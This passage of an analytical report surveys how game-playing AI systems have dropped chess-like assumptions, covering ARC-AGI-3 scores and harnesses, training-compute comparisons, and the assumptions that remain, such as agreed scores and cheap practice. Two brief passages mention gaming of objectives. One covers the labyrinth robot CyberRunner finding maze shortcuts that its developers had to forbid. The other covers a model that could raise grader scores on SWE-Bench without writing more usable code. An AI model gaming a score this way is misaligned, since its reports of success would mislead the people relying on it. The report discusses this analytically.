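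The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. An AI that scores 100% has therefore matched a typical person among those who succeeded, which is a more modest achievement than beating the best.

### Scores as of December 2026

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. By July the best official score was 7.78%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores that the foundation published on 4 December.

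| Model | Standard setup | AI company's adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported in November.

The two columns differ in how much a model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score to these two changes. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the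 changes.

There is some disagreement about which column to believe. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a similar gap, scoring 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness, the software around the model. The foundation has good reason to be suspicious of harnesses, because much of a system's skill can come from the people who designed its harness. In an early test, a harness that researchers had built with some of the public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

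The adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games. It lets a model remember what it was thinking, as the human testers could. The higher scores therefore seem the fairer comparison for judging whether an AI can work out unknown rules. The standard scores show how heavily that ability depends on memory.

### How the models work out the rules

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning and keeping track of the position. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, according to Constantin, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

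Schema, a system from the company Impossible Research and two universities, has a language model go through these steps explicitly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and what it needs to track about them.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
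3. It checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and corrects it if a prediction was wrong.
4. It plans inside the program, acts in the real game, and revises the program again when something unexpected happens.

A model that does this successfully has written its own simulator partway through the game. Its planner then has the rules, much as a chess program's does, and can test ideas without using real actions. MuZero also learned a model to plan with, but that model was an unreadable network that took a huge number of games to train. Schema's model is a short program, and a few dozen observations may be enough to correct it.

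With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). The same model had scored 13.33% on them in the foundation's setup. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached about 99%. For both results, the team reran any game that scored below 80, with a stronger model or at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. The public games are also easier, and anyone can study them in advance. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. So the improvement over 13.33% shows that writing and testing code helps a lot, but the 99% is weaker evidence of how well the models would play games that are really new.

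The private games in the foundation's competition are a better test of that. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one GPU for nine hours. It ran an open-source language model, compressed to fit, which tested its guesses with short bursts of actions. The model saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files so that it could still consult them after its working memory filled up. The entry did no training on the test games.

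A model may still have practised on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that developers could generate large numbers of them for training, and says something like this probably happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles. While solving one of those, Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. Human testers had presumably played video games before too, so some general experience doesn't disqualify a model. But saying that a model has never met a game means less if it has trained on thousands of similar ones.

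### Which of the four claims have fallen

| | Planner has the rules | Trainer can run the game | Player has met the game | Rules stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General game playing | Yes | For a few minutes | No | Yes |
| Language models in ARC-AGI-3 | Not at first | No | No | Yes |

MuZero drops the assumption that the planner is given the rules of the game. It matched a superhuman program at three board games while planning entirely in a model it had learned.

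Superhuman AI has only partly dropped the assumption that the trainer can run the game. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% without copies of the games to practice on, but those games were short and had no opponent, and the score compares it only with ordinary people. No program has done anything comparable in a game as hard as Go or poker, where every superhuman program had an executable copy of the game.

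AI has not been shown to be superhuman at games that are new to it. General game playing programs could play new competitive games but showed their strength only against each other, and the language models matched people only at puzzles. A stronger test would give a language model and a group of expert players the same new board game at the same moment, allow them equal time to study it, and have them play a long match.

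ARC-AGI-3 keeps the assumption that the rules stay fixed. The later levels of each game build on what the player learned in the earlier ones, so it helps to assume that the old rules still apply. That assumption would hurt a player in games where players can change the rules.

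## What each relaxation cost in compute, engineering and years

The resources needed to drop an assumption vary widely. AlphaStar's training took about six billion times as much computation as TD-Gammon's, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Yet Pluribus dropped one more assumption than Libratus, and its blueprint took about a five-hundredth of the processor time. The resources needed also depend on the size of the game, the year, the team's budget and the work of earlier teams.

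### The main systems compared

Researchers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In the table, "est." marks Epoch AI's estimates and a dash marks a missing figure. The second column lists the chess assumptions that are false in each program's game or, for MuZero, in its planner.

| System | Assumptions missing | Training compute | Hardware during play | Human games used | Special engineering | Standard reached |
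|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | None | No training run | 480 chess chips | — | Custom chips, handwritten chess knowledge | Beat the champion narrowly |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | Determinism | $1.8\times10^{13}$ FLOP (est.) | — | None | Handcrafted features | Close to the best humans |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | None | $1.9\times10^{21}$ FLOP (est.) | 48 TPUs | 160,000 | Three training stages | Beat a top player 4–1 |
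| AlphaZero, 2017 | None | $1.1\times10^{20}$ FLOP (est.) | 4 TPUs | None | Self-play on 5,000 TPUs | Superhuman |
| Libratus, 2017 | Determinism, perfect information | 25 million core-hours, including experiments and play | Supercomputer | None | Grouping of similar hands, overnight repairs | Superhuman |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Determinism, perfect information, two players | 12,400 core-hours | Two server processors | None | Limited look-ahead | Superhuman |
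| MuZero, 2019 | Known rules (planner only) | $4.8\times10^{19}$ FLOP (est.) | — | None | Learned model of the game | Matched AlphaZero |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | Perfect information, turns | $1.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP (est.) | One consumer GPU | 971,000 | League of 12 agents | Human-level |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Perfect information, turns | $6.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP (est.) | — | None | Extra rewards, reduced rules | Beat the champions 2–0 |
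| DeepNash, 2022 | Perfect information | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | — | None | A few handwritten rules | Human-level |
| Cicero, 2022 | Perfect information, turns, two players, opposed interests | Unknown | Up to 56 GPUs | 125,261 | Planner, language model, message filters | Human-level |
| Swift, 2023 | Turns | $5.3\times10^{16}$ FLOP (est.) | Computer on the drone | None | Simulator corrected with real flights | Human-level |
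| Obscuro, 2025 | Perfect information | None of its own | Six-core desktop | None | Evaluation borrowed from Stockfish | Superhuman |
| Ataraxos, 2025 | Perfect information | 3,072 GPU-hours | One GPU | None | Fast simulator | Superhuman |
| Generals.io agent, 2026 | Perfect information, turns | 672 GPU-hours | Laptop without a GPU | None | Fast simulator, easier early games | Superhuman |

The compute estimates are rough, and Epoch AI grades its entries as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Our World in Data describes two main ways to estimate compute when a paper doesn't report it. One uses the hardware and how long it ran, and the other counts operations from the network's design and the amount of data. For a self-taught program, the estimate also depends on whether it includes the computation that produced the practice games.

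Some estimates have changed by more than the widest of those margins. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's later table gives $3.4\times10^{20}$ and $6.5\times10^{20}$, which are at least 290 and 150 times lower, respectively. Comparing two programs by their FLOP figures is therefore risky unless the gap is enormous.

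The poker estimates don't match the reported running times either. Epoch AI estimates that Libratus used about 8,000 times as many FLOP as Pluribus. Measured in core-hours, the whole Libratus project used about 2,000 times as much computation as the Pluribus blueprint, and the Libratus blueprint alone used just under 500 times as much. Core-hours are the safer measure here because both teams used ordinary processors only two years apart.

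Epoch AI gives no training compute for DeepNash, Diplodocus or Cicero, so there is no usable figure for the compute it took to partly drop the assumption of opposed interests.

### Ataraxos for under $8,000

Ataraxos used 16 GPUs for a week to learn to play and four GPUs for four days to learn to guess hidden pieces:

$$16\times7\times24+4\times4\times24=3{,}072\text{ GPU-hours}.$$

Sokota and colleagues put the cost at less than \$8,000, at 2025 rental prices of at most \$2.60 per GPU-hour. They estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between \$3 million and \$4.5 million at 2025 prices for its older chips. The DeepNash paper gives only the number of machines, so they relied on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took.

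On these figures, DeepNash cost 375 to 560 times as much as Ataraxos. It played 34 times as many training games (5.5 billion, against 163 million), and each game cost 11 to 17 times as much. A million training games cost roughly \$550 to \$820 for DeepNash and less than \$50 for Ataraxos.

Newer hardware probably explains much of Ataraxos's low cost. Its GPUs cost slightly more per hour than DeepNash's TPUs but have about eight times the theoretical speed, so a dollar buys around six times as much computation. If the GPUs ran at a third of their theoretical speed, Ataraxos used about $3.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's current estimate for any version of AlphaGo.

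The \$8,000 also covers only the final training runs. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the search Ataraxos runs during play.

### The Generals.io agent and its simulator

The Generals.io agent trained on four GPUs for seven days, or 672 GPU-hours, which would cost about \$2,000 at an assumed price of \$3 per GPU-hour. Headline training costs tend to leave out experiments and evaluation. Straka and colleagues also list the compute for their other experiments, such as tests of different rewards and training schedules. The list totals 3,550 GPU-hours, more than five times the final run, not counting earlier development runs. Experiments and evaluation also took over half of Libratus's core-hours.

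Much of the engineering went into the simulator. On the same 64-thread computer, the new simulator ran about 78 times as fast as its predecessor, and moving it to a GPU multiplied the speed by another 63. The agent that played against people had trained on about 40 billion turns. Just playing that many turns would have taken the old simulator 52 days at its top speed, while the new one could do it in about 16 minutes on a GPU.

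To check that its fast simulator followed the rules, the team replayed 10,000 ranked human games in it and compared every square after every turn with the real game. All 10,000 matched. Ataraxos's simulator needed special code for Stratego's rules against endless chasing, which depend on earlier positions. It saved memory by reconstructing old positions when the training program needed them, instead of storing everything the players had seen.

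More of the engineering in earlier programs went into encoding knowledge of the game. Human.exe, the strongest handwritten Generals.io program, checks about thirty plans in a fixed order each turn and plays the first one that applies. It also infers where enemy armies might be hiding. The self-taught agent won all 13 of their rated games.

Teams have also shrunk. The DeepNash paper has 34 authors, the Ataraxos paper six and the Generals.io paper three. Author lists are a crude measure of labour, especially at large companies, but differences in how teams share credit can't alone explain a gap this large.

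### Why later successes cost less

The best evidence comes from OpenAI Five, because the same team trained it twice for the same game. The second version was much stronger, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about a fifth as much computation as the first. The team already knew which design worked when it trained the second version.

Compute fell by more in other games, though the programs compared also differ in more ways. Modicum narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8 with about 1/3,000 as many core-hours of preparation. In two-player Hanabi, Ataraxos set a record with about a hundredth of the compute used for the previous record. Epoch AI's compute estimate for the first version of KataGo is about 1/80 of that for the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, but the AlphaGo estimates are too unstable for that ratio to be reliable.

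StarCraft II is the main exception. The TStarBot-X paper reports that copying AlphaStar's methods with much less compute didn't work, and nobody has published a program of the same strength that needs much less compute. A list of later programs that succeeded with less compute leaves out games where the second attempt failed or never happened.

Part of the work behind a first success is finding a method, and some of that search may turn out to have been unnecessary. Researchers spent much of a decade developing special training methods for games with hidden information because they thought plain self-play with neural networks would fail. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues tested this belief on standard benchmark games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). Straka and colleagues report that in those tests, well-tuned general methods, which make successful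 actions more likely, did as well as the special ones or better. The benchmarks are far smaller than Stratego, but Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both learned with methods of this general kind.

### How many years it took

The time to superhuman play can be measured from a game's first program or from the first one that played like a weak amateur. The research project AI Impacts has estimated both times for several games, using human beginner level as the second starting point. The table adds more recent games and uses this report's definition of superhuman.

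| Game | First program | Beginner level | Superhuman | Years from first program | Years from beginner level |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| English draughts | 1951 | About 1956 | 1994 | 43 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1948 | By 1957 | 1997 or 2006 | 49 or 58 | 40 or 49 |
| Go | 1968 | Before 1987 | 2017 | 49 | Over 30 |
| Stratego | By 2007 | By 2022 | 2025 | At least 18 | At least 3 |
| Generals.io | By 2018 | — | 2026 | At least 8 | — |
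| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | Not yet | 28 so far | 28 so far |

The draughts dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. Chess has two possible end dates because Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't prove it was the stronger player. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts prefers 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and Kasparov was the top-rated human at 2851. The programs and the people were on different rating lists, which weakens that comparison.

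Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, chose 2017 as the end date for Go because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie that May and a newer version then won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. If the end date for chess is 1997, both games took 49 years from the first program. Go's end date is 20 years later, but work on Go also started 20 years later. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat the gap between the end dates as a measure of how much harder Go was.

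*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years from beginner level to AlphaStar's win over MaNa in 2018. The page's table labels that point superhuman, although the text calls it a high professional level. The count also starts with the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II, released in 2010.

The Stratego dates are imprecise because programs could have reached weak amateur level at almost any time between 2007 and 2022. Vincent de Boer, who later helped develop DeepNash, wrote a thesis about a Stratego program in 2007. Google DeepMind (2022) still described other Stratego programs as struggling to get beyond amateur level, and de Boer told Perolat and colleagues that before DeepNash he had never heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced player. Going from human-level to superhuman play took only about three years.

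The starting dates are poorly documented for older games too. The 1957 date for beginner-level chess comes from a graph that gives no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above that level in about 1950. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that for some other tasks, researchers tested programs only against experts, so nobody recorded when the programs passed beginners.

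Programs for newer games seem to take less time to develop, but they start with methods and hardware already used for other games. The first chess programmers had to invent game-tree search and wait for computers fast enough to use it, while Straka's team could start with self-play, modern networks and fast GPUs.

### The closest matched pairs

No experiment has isolated the compute, engineering and years that a single relaxation required. That would take two games that differ only in that assumption, and two equally good teams with the same budget, hardware and methods. A statistical model wouldn't help much either, because it would have to separate ten factors (the five assumptions, size, year, budget, hardware and method) using only the 15 systems in the main table. Teams also choose games they think they can master with their resources, so their spending partly reflects their budgets.

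Size alone makes a large difference to when programs reach champion level. Draughts, Othello, chess, shogi and Go all satisfy the five assumptions. According to *Progress in artificial intelligence*, a Wikipedia list, the number of possible games rises from about $10^{31}$ in draughts to $10^{360}$ in Go, and programs reached champion level in the five games over 23 years, from 1994 to 2017.

Go and two-player no-limit hold'em are useful to compare because they have similar numbers of positions. AlphaGo Master finished its run of 60 online wins in January 2017, the same month that Libratus beat its four opponents. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Master used $3.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP and Libratus $5.5\times10^{20}$, a difference well within the margin of error. These similar estimates don't establish that chance and hidden information require no extra compute, because the teams used different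 methods on different kinds of hardware, and two-player poker hides unusually little information.

Chess and Fog of War chess use the same board and pieces, and differ mainly in what the players can see. How much harder hiding the pieces made the problem depends on the measure. Obscuro came 28 years after Deep Blue, or 19 years after Rybka, so the added difficulty looks large in years. It looks negative in hardware, because Deep Blue needed 480 special chips while Obscuro ran on a desktop computer.

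Neither figure isolates the effect of the fog. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) describe decades of AI research on chess variants with hidden information, but ordinary chess received far more. Obscuro relied on that work through Stockfish's evaluation function, and was much weaker without the function. If programmers had started with Fog of War chess, it would have taken much more compute, engineering and time.

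Libratus and Pluribus had the same developers and played versions of the same game. Libratus's blueprint took nearly 500 times as many core-hours as Pluribus's, even though Pluribus's version had four more players. This suggests that relaxing an assumption doesn't multiply the compute by a fixed amount. A better explanation for the difference is that the developers learned how to look ahead less far and still play well.

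AlphaZero and MuZero come closest to a controlled experiment, because many of the same researchers built both and the main difference was that MuZero's planner had to learn the rules. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for MuZero is less than half its estimate for AlphaZero, but the margin of error is too wide to conclude that MuZero used less. It seems unlikely that learning the rules requires much more compute, at least when the program can still practise on the real game.

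Some game assumptions can't be dropped by adding compute alone. DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy program, lacked the conventions that people use in the seven-player game, and more self-play would not have taught it them. Diplodocus needed records of human games as well as compute.

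## Assumptions that every superhuman player has kept

Stratego, six-player poker and Generals.io are very different games, but the programs that beat leading players at them relied on the same assumptions. Each program had an exact definition of winning, could start another game as soon as one ended, and chose from moves that its software could list. Opponents couldn't change the rules, and new players couldn't join partway through a game. All of this is also true of chess, which makes these assumptions easy to overlook.

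| Assumption | What it means | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed final score | Everyone accepts the same test of who did better, and the test gives a definite answer | Deciding which of two essays is better |
| Cheap repeated practice | The program can start again as often as it likes, at little cost | A peace conference |
| A fixed list of legal moves | The program can list its options before choosing, and nothing else is possible | Running a company |
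| Rules no player can alter | Nothing a player does changes which moves are legal, what they lead to or how the scoring works | A parliament |
| A known set of players | Everyone who can act is there from the first move | A market that anyone can enter |

Each of these assumptions differs from knowing the rules. A newcomer may not know the legal moves or the scoring, even though both exist and stay the same.

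### An agreed final score

Haggling seems to lack an agreed score, because people judge a deal partly by whether it was fair and whether they would deal with the same person again. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced all this with a formula. The buyer has a private budget $B$ and the seller a private cost $C$. If they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

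$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}.$$

If the buyer's budget is \$50 and the seller's cost is \$30, the buyer scores 0.75 for agreeing on a price of \$35. The buyer scores zero if they fail to agree, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1. In some negotiations the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, so the buyer should walk away.

The team trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to buy 802 products from another copy of the same model. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers started walking away, so it raised its offers a little. Later it lowered them again, but by then it was better at keeping the seller talking, and about 90% of possible deals still went through. In one test it had \$56 to spend, opened at \$10, told the seller it could go no higher than \$30, and got the item for that price. Before training, the same model had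 opened at \$50 and paid \$56.

On 128 new products, the trained buyer averaged 0.77, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.40 against the same seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of the possible deals. The paper gives 0.408 as both the average reward in this test and the buyer's share of the gains in completed deals. These can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations earned nothing. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward was about 0.31, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

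This experiment keeps the assumption of an agreed score. The researchers chose the scoring formula, and computing it requires both sides' private limits. In a real negotiation, neither side knows the other's limit. No people took part, so the results can't show superhuman negotiation.

Tasks that only a person can judge are a harder test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models, such as Opus 5.5, as borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below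 it. Presumably a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR.

Superhuman play can't completely drop the assumption that there is an agreed way to tell who won, because observers need one to establish that a program beats the best people. At most, a program could learn without a score and then win by one that the judges accept.

### Practice that costs little

CyberRunner, a robot from ETH Zurich, learned to play the BRIO labyrinth without a simulator. In this physical game, a player turns two knobs to tilt a board and steer a steel ball past a series of holes. In *Sample-Efficient Learning to Solve a Real-World Labyrinth Game*, Bi and D'Andrea (2023) replaced the knobs with motors and put a camera above the board.

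1. It played on the real board, adjusting the motors 55 times a second. Its reward was the distance the ball advanced along the path.
2. A network learned from these recordings to predict how the ball and board would respond to the motors.
3. The policy practised on imagined runs generated by that network while the robot went on playing real ones.
4. The training program also mirrored the recordings along both axes, which turned one labyrinth into four.

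CyberRunner therefore built a model of the game from experience, much as MuZero did. It had to learn from a few hours of play on one physical copy of the game, without MuZero's unlimited supply of real games.

| | Preprint | Later version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice on the board | 5.05 hours | 6.06 hours |
| Robot's time | 15.73 s, average of successful runs | 14.48 s |
| Human record used for comparison | 15.95 s | 15.41 s |

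The later figures come from R&D World and The Next Web (2023). Lars Göran Danielsson, who had played since 1988, set the record of 15.41 seconds in 2022. According to Engadget's *Watch an AI robot learn how to demolish humans*, several people also practised for around six hours, and most still struggled with the labyrinth.

In the preprint's test, 38 of 50 runs succeeded. Their average time beat the 15.95-second record that Bi and D'Andrea used for comparison, but not the 15.41 seconds that Danielsson had set in 2022. The later version was about 6% faster than Danielsson, so CyberRunner counts as superhuman at speed on this one board. In the preprint's failed runs the ball fell into a hole, partly because the robot steered it very close to the holes. The evidence doesn't show that CyberRunner is more reliable than the best human, because nobody reports how often Danielsson fails.

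Its practice was slow by the standards of computer games but still easy to repeat. Five hours is enough time for about 1,150 complete runs, and after each failure a researcher just put the ball back at the start. To find out which parts of their method mattered, Bi and D'Andrea did 48 further training runs. They built a simulator for these because, at five hours each, they would have taken ten days of continuous play on the real board.

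A superhuman player can do without a simulator, at least in a short game for one player, but none has yet managed without repeated practice. A robot that beat the record on its first attempt at an unfamiliar labyrinth would be a counterexample.

### A fixed list of legal moves

CyberRunner also found ways to skip parts of the maze, and its developers, Bi and D'Andrea, had to forbid them by ending any run in which the ball skipped ahead. A chess program can't find similar shortcuts, because its software allows only legal moves. On a physical board, the motors can do whatever the hardware allows, and someone has to decide afterwards which results count.

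Even players that use language models still choose their formal actions from a list. Cicero could send any message, but it chose its orders from a list. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the buyer could say anything, but only five kinds of formal action affected the result, such as offering a price, accepting one or quitting.

An agent that writes software has far more freedom than a game player. It can install a tool, write a test or replace the whole program. Formally, it still has a fixed list of actions, since a language model chooses each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, but you can learn very little from that list about what the agent could write.

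METR tests such agents on tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it took them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In METR's original tests, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and showed that fast growth continues on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

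Of the five assumptions, this one has the strongest evidence against it, but that evidence shows how long a task agents can finish, not whether they beat the world's best programmers. If these tasks were games, the assumption would count as partly dropped at most. The tasks would still have an agreed score, because software can check the answers.

### Rules that no player can alter

In Peter Suber's game Nomic, players mainly change the rules. Suber called it "a game in which changing the rules is a move", according to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025). Players start with an ordinary set of rules, including a way to win, and Rule 101 requires them to obey whatever rules are in force.

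Suppose a player needs 100 points to win a game of Nomic and Alice has 60. If the others vote for a rule that lowers the target to 50, Alice wins at once. Another amendment could let a new player join, ban a kind of move, or give victory to whoever has the fewest points. Nomic can break every assumption in the table except that practice games are easy to run, though old practice games become much less useful when the rules change.

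A theorist could make the rules fixed again by treating the current rulebook as part of the position and each amendment as a move. This works for the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, because the software limits the possible changes. In Nomic, however, an amendment can be any sentence the players accept, and its effect depends on how they interpret it.

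Suber thought writing a program to track the rules and check each move would be as hard as playing, because the program would need constant revision. That obstacle is smaller now that language models can turn English rules into working code. A model still can't code a disputed rule correctly until the players settle what it means.

Two experiments with language models come fairly close to Nomic. In *NomicLaw* (2025), models propose laws for four dilemmas about governing AI and vote on them over five rounds. A winning proposal earns 10 points, and a tie earns 5. Models can vote for their own proposals, and if they all do, they all tie. But no law they pass changes the voting or the points.

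*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes RuleForge, in which one agent looks for cases that a rulebook leaves ambiguous and another amends the rulebook to resolve them. The second agent can also add rules about which rules take priority. But these rules apply to the cases, and the agents' own goals don't change. Neither experiment lets a player alter the contest it is in, so neither shows how well a language model would play Nomic.

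### A known set of players

Each game has a fixed number of players, even on public ladders, where anyone can sign up and a program's opponents aren't known in advance. Pluribus had no information about its opponents except that there were five of them and that nobody else could join the hand.

A simplified version of the Lemonade Stand Game shows why the number of players matters. Players stand around a clock face, and each scores the distance in hours to the nearest rival. If Alice, Bob and Carol stand at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, each scores 4. If Dave then joins at 2 o'clock, Carol still scores 4, but the other three score 2. With four players from the start, they could all have scored 3 by standing three hours apart. The original positions were an equilibrium for three players, so Alice and Bob lost points because a fourth joined, not because they misjudged anyone's strategy.

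In open markets, a program doesn't know who will take part or how many people there will be. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a computer can't simulate a market's participants because information about what they want doesn't exist until they act. A newcomer makes this worse, since the program may have no record of that person's behaviour. None of the superhuman game programs had to deal with this.

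### All five chess assumptions at once

No program appears to have shown superhuman play with all five chess assumptions dropped. Pluribus came closest by handling chance, hidden cards and five opponents, but its game was still zero-sum, the players took turns, and it was given the rules. Cicero also dropped the assumptions of turns and opposed interests, but Diplomacy has no dice, and Cicero was given the rules and reached only human level.

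The card game Mao breaks nearly all of these assumptions because its rules are secret and it has several players, who can penalise each other out of turn. Consistently beating good Mao players would be a better test of whether a program can play without several of these assumptions at once than another victory at a famous board game.

### Will the remaining assumptions fall?

Programs have succeeded at games that lack many of the features that make chess easier for them, so it is natural to expect them to succeed without the remaining ones too.

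1. Researchers once thought strong play depended on certain assumptions, and programs then became superhuman without them.
2. Some programs did without several of these assumptions together.
3. Doing without them soon became much cheaper.
4. Therefore, programs will eventually do without the remaining assumptions too.

People who expect such progress usually make a broader or narrower claim. DeepMind said that the methods behind DeepNash could be a "game changer" in the real world, for example in managing traffic, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game-changer*. Gabriele Farina, senior author on the Ataraxos paper, told Zewe that real tasks often have too many hidden possibilities to list, and that general-purpose algorithms that can handle this are a big step forward.

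Cotra (2026), drawing on a METR study of Anthropic, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI speeds up AI research and the gains compound, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A superintelligent system could presumably cope with changing rules.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes the narrower prediction that AI will solve every solvable task whose answers are easy to check. A task qualifies if people agree on what a good answer is and a computer can check many answers quickly and accurately. It also helps if the computer can rank the answers. Wei's prediction therefore covers games with unusual moves, rules or players, but it assumes that people agree on how to score the game and that the AI can practice quickly and at scale.

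*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) also assumes that games have scores. It proposes that AI could keep improving by playing language games with itself, and it defines a language game as rules that a programmer could write as code, plus a score for each player. Even a system that invented its own games in this way would need a score for each one.

The first premise is true of hidden information, where researchers spent years on special methods because they expected ordinary self-play to fail. It is less true of chance, since a backgammon program nearly matched the best humans before any program beat the world chess champion. The second premise is true, but no superhuman program has dropped more than about half of chess's assumptions at once.

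Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent were cheap largely because their fast simulators could run enormous numbers of practice games. Their low cost therefore supports the third premise less than it seems to. It is a reason to expect more success where practice is easy to repeat, but it doesn't show that programs can do without such practice.

Even with true premises, the record is short. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much it can support. If $s$ out of $n$ similar cases have gone one way, the rule puts the chance that the next will do the same at

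$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Counting two players and opposed interests separately, chess has six assumptions, and superhuman programs have clearly dropped four. The rule gives a 5/8 chance that the next assumption will be dropped, and only about a 16% chance that all five in the table will be. Counting the two partly dropped assumptions as dropped raises these figures to 7/8 and 58%. The calculation is crude because it treats assumptions that haven't been dropped yet as if they never will be. It also assumes that the remaining assumptions are much like the ones already dropped.

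### Games that researchers choose

Researchers tend to choose games that they can score and replay, because otherwise they can't train a program or publish a convincing result. Wei similarly observes that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check, and that others would have struggled to become popular. If researchers rarely attempt games that lack scores or can't easily be replayed, the record of success would look the same whether or not those assumptions are essential, so it provides little evidence either way.

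Reed thinks most valuable work has neither. Reed argues that a person can't get good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulation doesn't help either, partly because the simulator's designers can't recognise success at a task they don't understand. The Decoder raised the same problem about DeepNash in 2022, noting that simulating everyday situations was still largely unsolved.

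Scores can also be wrong. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs. A model trained to satisfy the graders could keep improving its score without writing more usable code.

Results from real workplaces suggest that this gap is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has also said its models do worse on work that employees assign than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what the difference means. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found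 faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Diplodocus and Cicero reached human level in Diplomacy in 2022, and no program has since shown superhuman play in a game where players need each other's help. This apparent stall may partly reflect a lack of tests, since a convincing match would take thousands of hours of human play and current models haven't had one. But the original difficulty remains, because no simulator can show how a particular person will react to a broken promise. Games with shared interests may be hard for programs partly because realistic practice takes so many hours of play with people.

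### Can general models do without their own practice games?

General models are the best answer to these objections. AlphaZero had to play millions of games to learn shogi, but a language model can apply what it has learned elsewhere to a task it has never practised. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the best models worked out the rules within a few dozen actions.

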